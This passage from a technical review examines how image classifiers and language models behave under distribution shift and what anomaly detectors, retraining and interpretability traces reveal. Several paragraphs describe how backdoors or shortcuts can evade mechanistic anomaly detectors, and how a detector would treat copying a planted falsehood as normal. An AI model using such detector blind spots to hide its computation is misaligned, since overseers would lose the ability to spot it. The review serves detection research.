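Another possible answer to Li and colleagues' argument is to change what the detector is meant to detect. A photograph so dark that nobody can tell a cow from a camel yields low confidence. Li and colleagues would call an alarm on it a mistake because the photograph comes from the usual source. By Averly and Chao's definition, the alarm is right whenever the model misclassifies the photograph, which happens about half of the time because the model has to guess. Confidence scores make more sense as estimates of how likely the model is to be wrong than as tests of where an input came from.

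Better features can also improve detection. Training on extra classes helped in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, a network that learned its features without labels, beat a comparable supervised classifier in every detection test once it had a final layer for ImageNet. Its features aren't limited to those that separate the known classes. *CORE* takes a different approach, combining confidence with a score for the part of the features that the classifier ignores.

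Li and colleagues argue that hybrid scores, larger models and training on unfamiliar images don't correct the mismatch. The benchmark partly supports their claim about training. On CIFAR-100, training on unfamiliar images raised the AUROC on near images to 0.883, compared with 0.81 for the maximum logit. But the unfamiliar images used in training resembled one of the near test sets, and there was no comparable gain on far images, where several methods without such training did better.

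If a network labels dog images "cat" through the same features that cats activate, a mechanistic anomaly detector is not wrong to leave them unflagged, because the network is using its usual mechanism.

### What a high score implies about the mechanism

An input from a new class in a familiar style usually gets a high anomaly score because some of the known features are weak or absent. The score is little evidence of an unusual mechanism, because the final layer still combines the features in the usual way. A low score doesn't prove that the mechanism is the usual one either, since the backdoor that copies the features of a camel on sand gets a low score while working through a different mechanism.

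For far images, a high score is more likely to indicate an unusual computation, but only because a large change of style can leave the constants in control. One could check this directly by comparing the network's label with the label it gives when a late layer's features are zero. If the two agree and the margin between the classes is about the same, the picture had little influence on the answer. Such cases are unusual but mostly harmless, and a detector that reports them will report a great many scanned pages. The benchmarks don't include this check. (Functional attribution, too, was better at far images than at near ones.)

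When a network correctly classifies a restyled image of a known class, a high score doesn't mean that the constants took over. The constants favour the same label for every picture, so in a network with 1,000 equally common classes, they alone would be right on about one image in a thousand. The ImageNet classifier was right on about 35% of the added images, so in nearly all of those correct cases, something in the picture must have led it to the label. The network may have used its usual features at reduced strength, or others that happen to work for drawings, and the score is the same either way. The circuits that Banerjee and colleagues found for different styles suggest that other units are often involved, but it is still unknown whether those units have a different function.

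## What retraining on shifted data changes inside a model

Detector scores don't show whether a model uses a different computation on an unfamiliar picture, but retraining the model gives another kind of clue. After a shift, developers can retrain one part of a network on a few labelled examples of the new data and freeze the rest. If accuracy recovers, the frozen parts were still supplying what the task needs, but the recovery often doesn't show that the shift did its damage in the retrained part.

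### Label shift only needs new constants

A formula can repair label shift without any retraining. Suppose that camels make up 1% of the company's photographs, and that the classifier gives one photograph a 20% probability of showing a camel. Then the desert tour operator signs up and camels rise to 30%. Writing q for probabilities after the shift, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

q(y|x) = p(x|y) q(y) / q(x)

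Label shift leaves p(x|y) the same, so dividing the second line by the first removes it:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × [q(y)/p(y)] × [p(x)/q(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class (it is one over the density ratio), so multiplying the first two and rescaling the results to add up to 1 is enough. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) calls this the prior probability adjuster.

| Class | Old probability | New share / old share | Product | New probability |
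|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 0.20 | 0.30/0.01 = 30 | 6.00 | 0.91 |
| Cow | 0.80 | 0.70/0.99 = 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The predicted label changes from "cow" to "camel". The correction adds about 3.75 to the constant for "camel" in the network's last layer and leaves every feature and weight unchanged. That amount is the natural logarithm of 30/0.707, or about 42, which is the factor by which the odds of "camel" increased. For a photograph too dark to show any ground, the constants alone decide the prediction, so the probability of "camel" rises from 1% to 30%.

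The formula assumes that the old probabilities were calibrated, so that about 20% of the photographs with a prediction of 0.20 showed camels. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that this isn't true of modern neural networks. If only 5% of those photographs showed camels, the correct new probability would be 0.69, not 0.91. They found that recalibrating the outputs and then applying an older algorithm, which needs no retraining, was a strong competitor to newer methods that retrain the classifier. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) concentrate on estimating the new class frequencies, which the formula also needs.

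A correction of this sort can succeed even when the shift was not a label shift. Heiser and colleagues multiply each class's probability by a weight, chosen so that the average prediction matches the new class shares. They prove that this lowers the log-loss on the new data under any kind of shift, unless the average already matched. For example, when the dairy farms in dry country join, the classifier predicts too many camels because of errors on photographs taken on sand. Scaling down its camel probabilities on all photographs would still lower the loss.

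### Which layers are best to retrain

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on a large dataset, then continued training them on a small labelled sample of shifted data, typically 400 to 5,000 images. In each run they retrained one block of layers and froze the others. The networks had three or four blocks and a final layer.

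They tested seven shifts. Two damage the pictures with noise, blur and so on. Two keep the classes but change the subgroups within them, such as which vegetables appear under "vegetables". CIFAR-Flip keeps the pictures and reverses the numbering of the ten labels, so that 0 becomes 9 and 9 becomes 0. The last two break a shortcut. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background, land or water, and in CelebA, hair colour goes with gender. The new data contain all combinations equally often. The table gives accuracy in percent on the new data:

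| Shift | Best part to retrain | No retraining | Whole network | Best part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, damaged pictures | First block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet, damaged pictures | First block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | A middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30, new subgroups | A middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip, new labels | Last layer | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
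| Waterbirds, shortcut broken | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA, shortcut broken | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

The pattern is neat, but the margins over retraining everything are mostly small, and those on Living-17 and Waterbirds could be noise. (The accuracies below 50% in the last two rows are probably those of the worst group, since there are only two classes.) Updating early layers also worked better on damaged pictures when the networks had no labels and adapted by making their own predictions more consistent. Updating the first layer alone raised accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures from 67.8% to 75.4%, while updating the last layer did not improve it.

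Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix B and sets negative results to zero, and the last layer takes a weighted sum. Suppose all the first layer's results are positive on ordinary pictures, and the new pictures are photographic negatives, x′ = −x. Every result is then zero, and retraining the last layer can't recover the lost information. Replacing B with −B restores the original outputs. If instead the pictures stay the same and the correct output changes sign, flipping the signs of the last layer's weights is enough. Retraining only the first layer may not be, because the output can't be negative if the last layer's weights are all positive.

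They also infer from the independence of causal mechanisms in the world that a shift calls for a change in one region of the network. That is a plausible guess for blur, but one change in the world can affect several parts of a network, as with the yellow lens coating.

### A repair in one place, a change in another

CIFAR-Flip is pure concept shift (Lee and colleagues call this a label shift), so the shift changes no layer's computation. Yet retraining only the last layer beats retraining the whole model by 7.9 percentage points, the largest margin in the table. The best layer to retrain therefore need not be one whose computation changed.

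They also ran a test in which they knew where the damage was, because they caused it by adding noise to the weights of one part of a trained network. They then retrained each part in turn:

| Part retrained | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
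| Third block | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Whole network | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

In the first three columns, retraining the damaged block works best. In the fourth, retraining the third block works as well as retraining the last layer, presumably because the third block can learn features that suit the last layer's altered weights. Someone who didn't know where the noise was could easily misidentify the damaged part. Real shifts are even harder to diagnose because they change the inputs, not the weights.

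Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage of retraining one block to small samples, because retraining everything on a few hundred images can overwrite what the network had learned about cases missing from the sample. On damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, the advantage shrank as the sample grew. It also depended on the optimiser. With stochastic gradient descent on tissue images from a new hospital, retraining only the first, embedding layer of a vision transformer gave 95.6%, against 92.3% for the whole network. With AdamW, another common optimiser, the figures were 96.9% and 96.4%, and the network already got 96.2% without any retraining. On satellite images with a larger transformer, retraining everything did slightly better than retraining the last three blocks (52.9% against 52.4%).

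Later work still retrains only selected layers, but gives less support for treating the selection as a diagnosis. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) examined an image classifier's ordinary test errors, with no shift involved. An earlier version of the paper presented the success of a method that picks three of seven layer groups as evidence that it finds the ones that need repair. The new version tested all 35 combinations of three groups. Retraining layers with large gradients worked well, but some other choices worked better, and retraining those with the smallest gradients added 13 to 20 errors to the original 453. A layer-selection method should therefore have to beat the other possible selections. Most claims for such methods, including the one in the table of seven shifts, rest on far fewer comparisons.

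Two other results show how the measurement itself shapes the answer:

- *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that the layers that rescale activations change in proportion to the size of the data shift. All the other layers were frozen, so the change could not have appeared anywhere else.
- *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) concerns networks that stand in for physics simulations. After a change of geometry, small added modules reached an error of 0.0412 with every pretrained weight frozen, against 0.0387 for retraining everything. When the shift grew, the advantage of retraining everything increased from 0.0024 to 0.0043 with one way of distributing the training samples, and fell from 0.0025 to 0.0009 with another.

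The second result comes from a single draw of data, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But if sampling the new data differently can reverse the trend, the amount of retraining a network needs doesn't depend on the shift alone. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) applies the approach to robot control, with separate shifts in appearance, clutter, objects and the wording of instructions, and uses a diagnostic to set how much each region of the network may change.

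### Shortcuts and the last layer

A classifier that fails on the dairy farms in dry country, because it still goes by the ground, may never have learned what a cow looks like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often do learn it but give it too little weight. They trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds and measured accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of bird type and background. Then they replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey:

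| Training pictures | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks in the second and third rows recognised birds almost as well as the one that never saw a background. They were pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the bird features may have come from there, although Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets without ImageNet pretraining.

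Their repair, deep feature reweighting, keeps the features and replaces the last layer. They train the new one on held-out data with equally many examples from each group, so that relying on the background no longer pays. These are the accuracies before and after:

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
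| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (how two sentences relate) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Some loss of average accuracy is expected after the repair, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut works. The repair also changes the model's usual mechanism, so anyone who used a trusted set to describe the old one would have to run that set through the new model and describe the mechanism again.

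The earlier layers do not always supply the features that a new last layer needs. Kirichenko and colleagues joined pictures of cars and trucks to handwritten digits that predicted the label perfectly, and a new last layer could not identify the vehicle well. A new last layer also did little to reduce an ImageNet classifier's preference for texture over shape. Training it on restyled pictures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks can discard key attributes before the last layer, and that a classifier trained on features from all layers does significantly better on the groups where accuracy is worst. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) found that an objective designed to improve the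 earlier layers' features also improved the results of last-layer retraining, which suggests that the ordinary features could be improved.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why last-layer retraining had seemed to work even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They found that the gains came mainly from better balance between groups in the held-out set, sometimes achieved indirectly by balancing classes or by giving more weight to examples the model got wrong. With the same balance as in training, last-layer retraining was no better than ordinary training. The experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis, which was that training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point dominated by the majority groups, and that fresh data undo the resulting bias. Last-layer retraining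 therefore works because the new data break the link between label and background, and the main benefit of retraining only the last layer is that it takes less compute.

### Fine-tuning can leave the old mechanism in place

Developers often fine-tune a model on clean data that lacks the shortcut. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested whether this removes the model's reliance on the shortcut. Their test requires a definition of when two models work the same way.

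One definition of mechanistic similarity assumes that a few independent factors, such as shape and background, generate each picture. Changing one factor while keeping the others gives an altered picture, for example the same cow on different ground. A model is invariant to a factor if randomly changing it doesn't raise the model's loss, and two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of factors. A classifier that uses only the ground is invariant to shape, and one that uses only shape is invariant to the ground, so the two are dissimilar even if both get every training picture right. Because the definition concerns behaviour, two networks with entirely different circuits count as similar if they ignore the same factors. Whether two models count as similar also depends on which factors the researchers vary.

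Lubana and colleagues combined this with the geometry of the loss. Take the weights of two trained models, θ₁ and θ₂, and move between them in a straight line:

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₁ + t θ₂, with t going from 0 to 1

There is a barrier between two networks if the loss along the path between them rises above the corresponding weighted average of the two endpoint losses. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains after matching up the networks' units, the networks are mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones.

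Lubana and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, some of which had a small box added at a position that depended on the class. The networks learned to use the box. The researchers then fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, there was no loss barrier between the old and new weights, and the two models reacted similarly to altered pictures. A barrier and different behaviour appeared only when the learning rate was large or the box had predicted the class perfectly in training.

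A second experiment measured the remaining reliance. The networks had seen boxes in 60% of their training pictures and then got 2,500 clean ones. A model that ignores the box should score the same in the first three columns and about 10%, or chance, in the last, where the picture comes from another class but the box stays:

| Retraining | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | Picture swapped, box kept |
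|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Whole network, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After any of the first three methods, the model works on clean pictures but follows the box whenever one appears. Last-layer retraining fails here, probably because the clean pictures contain no boxes, so training on them doesn't penalise weights that respond to boxes. By contrast, the balanced sets that Kirichenko and colleagues used contained misleading backgrounds.

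The last row is Lubana and colleagues' method. While training on clean pictures, it pushes the weights to a point separated from the old weights by a barrier, and brings each class's average features with and without boxes closer together. It needs both the old data and the clean data. It worked less well on CIFAR-100, where a model first trained with boxes in 90% of the pictures still scored 72.9% with the box and 28.5% without it after the repair.

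This complicates anomaly detection, because following the box was the model's usual mechanism before fine-tuning. If the developers then draw a new trusted set from clean pictures, the same computation becomes a mechanistic anomaly, much like an unintended backdoor. The boxes are artificial and very easy to learn, so real shortcuts may fade more readily. The test measures only behaviour, so it can't show whether fine-tuning weakened the circuit for the box or left it intact but idle. Comparing that circuit before and after fine-tuning would help show which happened.

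### How a component responds to a small change in the data

Retraining experiments compare a model before and after a large change. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, estimate the effect of a very small one without retraining at all. Their susceptibilities borrow an idea from physics, where one learns about a material by applying a weak field and measuring the response. The field here is a slight change in the mixture of training data:

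new mixture = (1 − h) × old data + h × probe data

The probe data might be computer code or legal text. As in functional attribution, the method samples from a cloud of weights around the trained ones. For a component such as an attention head, let φ be the rise in loss on the old data when only that head's weights depart from their trained values. The susceptibility χ measures how fast the average of φ over the cloud changes as h increases from zero:

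χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here n and β set how tightly the loss confines the cloud, and ΔL is the loss on the probe data minus the loss on the old data. We can estimate the right-hand side using only samples from the existing cloud. Suppose three samples give φ = 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and ΔL = 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The covariance is about −0.007, so χ is about +0.007. Head settings that are worse for the old data are relatively better for the probe data, so mixing in some probe data would move the cloud towards those settings.

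The same calculation can be done for a single word in its context. Once the head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make this word less likely. The head therefore probably helps to predict the word, which Baker and colleagues call expression. A positive value suggests that the head makes the word less likely, which they call suppression.

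They applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers, and looked for patterns across heads and words. One pattern, in which all the heads respond alike, accounts for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mostly reflects where words begin and end. The second pattern accounts for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separates the five heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, from the other eleven. The same split appeared in all four training runs they examined, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They could check this split because earlier work had already identified the circuit.

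Susceptibilities describe how the distribution of plausible weights would respond to different training data. They don't describe how a network with fixed weights responds to different inputs, so a head with a large susceptibility to legal text may not process legal documents in any special way. The formula also covers only small changes in the data, and replacing every photograph with a sketch is a large one. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a word's susceptibility for a head and the change in the word's loss when they removed that head, so susceptibilities and head removal measure different things. The estimates depend on how well the sampler explores the distribution of weights, and each head needs its own set of samples.

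## Traces of language models on unfamiliar inputs

General-purpose language models contain no planted mechanism that researchers can use to check a method. Researchers run a prompt, record which internal features become active, and often alter some of them to see whether the reply changes. Recording the features gives correlational evidence about the mechanism, while altering them gives causal evidence.

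The kinds of shift apply to language models if x is the whole prompt and y is the correct reply. New wording and longer numbers are then covariate shift. Semantic shift has no exact counterpart, because a language model has no fixed list of classes. The closest case is a question about someone the model never learned about, where the correct reply is to say it doesn't know.

### Names the model does not recognise

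A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction is a feature, and people can often tell what makes it active. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used such dictionaries to look for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The score of a feature for known entities was

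separation = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

*Do I Know This Entity?* scores features for unknown entities by subtracting how often each feature is active on known entities from how often it is active on unknown ones. It then picks the features with the highest score on their worst entity type, so that a feature has to work for songs as well as for players. The best unknown-entity feature becomes active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and on the made-up film title "20 Angry Men".

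Adding that feature's direction to the activations at the end of a name made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Editing the weights so that no component could write in that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. These results are causal and used random features as controls, but the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, and ordinary prompts may never move the activations that far. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

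The features affect recall as well as refusal. In Gemma 2, early attention heads combine a name's tokens at its last token, and later heads read facts from there. The later heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-entity direction makes them attend less even to known ones.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the rest of the route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, drew a graph of which features influenced which on a single prompt, and then tested the graph by altering features in the real model. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the route is roughly as follows:

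1. Features that respond to the question-and-answer format activate a group of "can't answer" features, which push the reply towards an apology. This seems to happen for any question, so refusal is the default.
2. Features for personal names activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. The name "Michael Jordan" also activates features specific to him, and these activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
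4. The "known" features inhibit both the "unfamiliar name" and the "can't answer" features.
5. Other features, which respond to the topic of sport, push towards naming one. With the apology suppressed, the reply is "Basketball".

For the invented name Michael Batkin, the third and fourth steps don't happen. The sport features still promote naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

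A partly familiar name can get through step four even when the model lacks the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write, a plausible guess for a researcher in his field. His name had activated several of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and they suppressed the refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited these features, the model refused. It also refused, without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project.

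The gate that controls whether the model answers or refuses therefore responds more to the name than to the fact. A model usually has facts about the names it recognises, and in that sense the gate relies on a shortcut, much as the cow-and-camel classifier relies on the ground. In the Karpathy case, the usual mechanism for known names suppresses refusal. Unlike in the Jordan case, no stored fact supplies the answer, so a detector would have to examine the recall step to find the difference.

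The trace is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to intervene much more strongly than the natural activations, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they publish the successful examples.

Refusal isn't the default in every model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, it was wrong about two thirds of the time and never refused. The model's refusals therefore seem to depend more on a date in the question than on whether it has the answer. The date isn't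 the only factor, though. Among the questions about later events, a probe on the activations just before the first word of the reply could tell refusals from wrong answers, beating the best prediction from the question text alone by 9.6 percentage points.

Kazei then pushed the activations along the direction the probe had found, at that one moment only, for 30 questions of each type. The push sizes are multiples of the average length of the activation vector:

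| Original reply and what happened to it | Away from refusal, 1.2 | No push | Towards refusal, 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer: becomes a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal: stays a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answer: stays correct | 93% | 100% | 53% |

When the activations were pushed hardest along the direction, every wrong answer began with refusal wording such as "As of", but most replies still went on to give an answer. Forcing those opening words without changing the activations had about the same effect, so the direction mainly controls how the reply begins. Removing the refusals exposed wrong answers in 77% of cases, which suggests that the refusals were not usually masking correct ones.

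Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and refuses only in a special state, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Part of the evidence is that one sparse autoencoder contained no feature for invented answers, but this is weak because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations. Qwen's behaviour also supports the conclusion, since it refused about a third of the later questions that it failed to answer, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5%. Kazei attributes the difference to how developers train the models after the initial training on text. The same shift in the questions can therefore activate a dedicated mechanism in one model and hardly any in another.

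### A new rule in the prompt

Pure concept shift does not change the internal computation of a model with fixed weights, but a new rule written into the prompt is part of the input and can change it. If a prompt states that Oslo is the capital of Poland and then asks for the capital of Poland, this is concept shift when only the question counts as the input, and covariate shift when the whole prompt does.

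Recall of a stored fact, which would give "Warsaw", now competes with copying from the prompt, which would give "Oslo". According to the literature that *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reviews, a model stores facts mostly in its MLP layers, which work like a table of keys and values, and attention layers retrieve them. Copying relies instead on induction, which continues repeated sequences.

Language models usually follow a passage that contradicts their stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single contradicting passage in 97% to 100% of cases when they had been unsure of the fact, and in 94% to 99% when they had been confident. It also cites Cheng and colleagues (2024), who found that placing an unrelated passage before a question made six models drop, in over 60% of cases, an answer they otherwise gave. Both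 results concern only behaviour. To explain why models suppress known answers, the paper suggests that attention heads stop attending to the passage and MLP layers overwrite it with stored knowledge, but these mechanisms would instead explain why a model ignores a passage.

The intervention results come mainly from switching off attention heads. Yu and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), found that some heads promote the memorised answer and others promote the answer in the prompt. These roles depend on the input, as they did for the name movers that carried different signals in different prompts, so switching off one group may not steer a model reliably. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) tried such steering on substitution conflicts, where a false name replaces the true one in an otherwise ordinary text, and coherent conflicts, where the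 whole text supports the false claim. Half of the heads that most promoted the prompt's answer in substitution conflicts promoted the memorised answer in coherent ones. The effect of switching off several heads together also differs from the sum of their separate effects.

*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) finds copying easier to induce than recall and describes a simpler control. Minder and colleagues (2025) found a single direction in one layer that continuously controls how much a model relies on the prompt versus its stored knowledge. They had first fine-tuned the models on a task that required choosing between the two, so the training may have strengthened this control or even created it.

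Less is known about prompts that redefine labels, for example by using "negative" to label good reviews. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reviews the closest findings, which are that label words in the examples collect information in the early layers that the model later uses for its prediction, and that some attention heads promote wrong answers when the examples are wrong.

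Anomaly detection has difficulty distinguishing a legitimate correction from a planted falsehood because the model can use the same copying mechanism to answer from either. If the trusted set contains prompts in which the model properly followed the text, the detector would classify copying as normal, even when the model copies a falsehood from a retrieved document.

### Arithmetic outside the usual range

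Xu assumed that a model which learned to add would do nothing new on larger numbers, and the traces give mixed support. The best support comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found that it adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating that the sum is near 92 and another working out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. (Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as people do at school.)

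The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in astronomical tables, in a column of costs, and in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998. This is causal evidence that one component performs the same function in quite different text, as one would hope under covariate shift.

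*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found individual neurons that each carry out a heuristic, such as responding when the result lies in a certain range, and argued that models do arithmetic by combining many of these rather than by following a general procedure. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared sums written as symbols, code and words. Among the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B, it counted 387, 389 and 411 result-range neurons in the three formats. In Llama 3.2 1B, the counts were 92, 151 and 71. These counts don't show whether the neurons determine the answer.

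de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested the effect on answers in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,000 sums in digits and in words, and estimated which MLP units made it prefer its own answer to the sum over its answer to the same problem with the signs flipped. Since this uses the model's own answers, it works even where most of them are wrong. The top 1% of units for digits made up the numeric circuit.

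| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of 1% of the units would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian circuits share far more units with the numeric ones than expected by chance. Within a format, the model almost always failed on problems where it barely used the numeric circuit. When it did use that circuit, it was right more often, but far from always. Replacing activations in those units confirmed that their causal effect also predicts which problems the model solves. De Varda and colleagues note that sharing units doesn't prove that the formats share an algorithm. Still, the model often fails here when it doesn't use its usual computation, whereas the classifier mislabels the cow on sand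 because it does.

Models can also fail when their usual heuristic meets more cases that it can't handle. They write a sum from left to right, although carries move from right to left. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) hypothesize that a model looks only one digit ahead. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the hundreds digit needs a carry. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, and whether there is a carry depends on the units, which the heuristic ignores. The model therefore has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

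Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B made most of their first-digit errors on such sums. Probes on their activations when they wrote the first digit recovered the units digit of the result with less than 24% accuracy, which fits the hypothesis. Llama 3 8B writes three digits as one token, so it has to compute all of them at once, and probes on its activations recovered every digit well. This evidence is correlational, since nobody intervened on the lookahead.

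Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they observed. Their calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common, but 9, the sum that leaves the carry in doubt, is the most common. With random digits it comes up in 10 of 100 combinations, so the heuristic should get 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% right, and the models mostly do a little better than that. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3 and the sums that leave it in doubt make up 30% of combinations, so the same heuristic should get only 85% right. Accuracy did fall with more numbers. Under this covariate shift, the computation may stay the same while the sums that leave the carry in doubt become three times as common.

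Longer numbers raise the question of what a model learned. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) starts from the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of "quus", which equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their answers fit both rules. A network's fixed weights determine its output for every longer sum, but its results on short sums don't show what that output will be.

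They fine-tuned small models on addition up to a certain length and then tested longer numbers:

| Model and longest training numbers | What training added | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 15 digits | Nothing | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 15 digits | Numerical features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 20 digits | Nothing | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
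| Qwen3 0.6B, 20 digits | Numerical features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 20 digits | Markers for digit columns | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

A probe could read the last digit of the sum from the plain Llama model's activations only 12.7% of the time, barely above chance. After the model was trained with numerical features, the probe succeeded 84.8% of the time, but the model still failed on numbers a few digits longer. Information that a probe can read therefore does not guarantee a procedure that works on longer numbers. The column markers helped most at the longest lengths, which suggests that part of the difficulty is lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't fully separate difficulty representing long numbers from difficulty adding them.

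Accuracy declines more gradually in larger models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits to add. Accuracy fell in all of them as the numbers got longer, except that Gemini did much better when it had access to code. Most mistakes came from shifting one number a few places against the other or getting a carry wrong in a column that added up to 9 or 10. These two errors explained 87.9% of Claude's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's.

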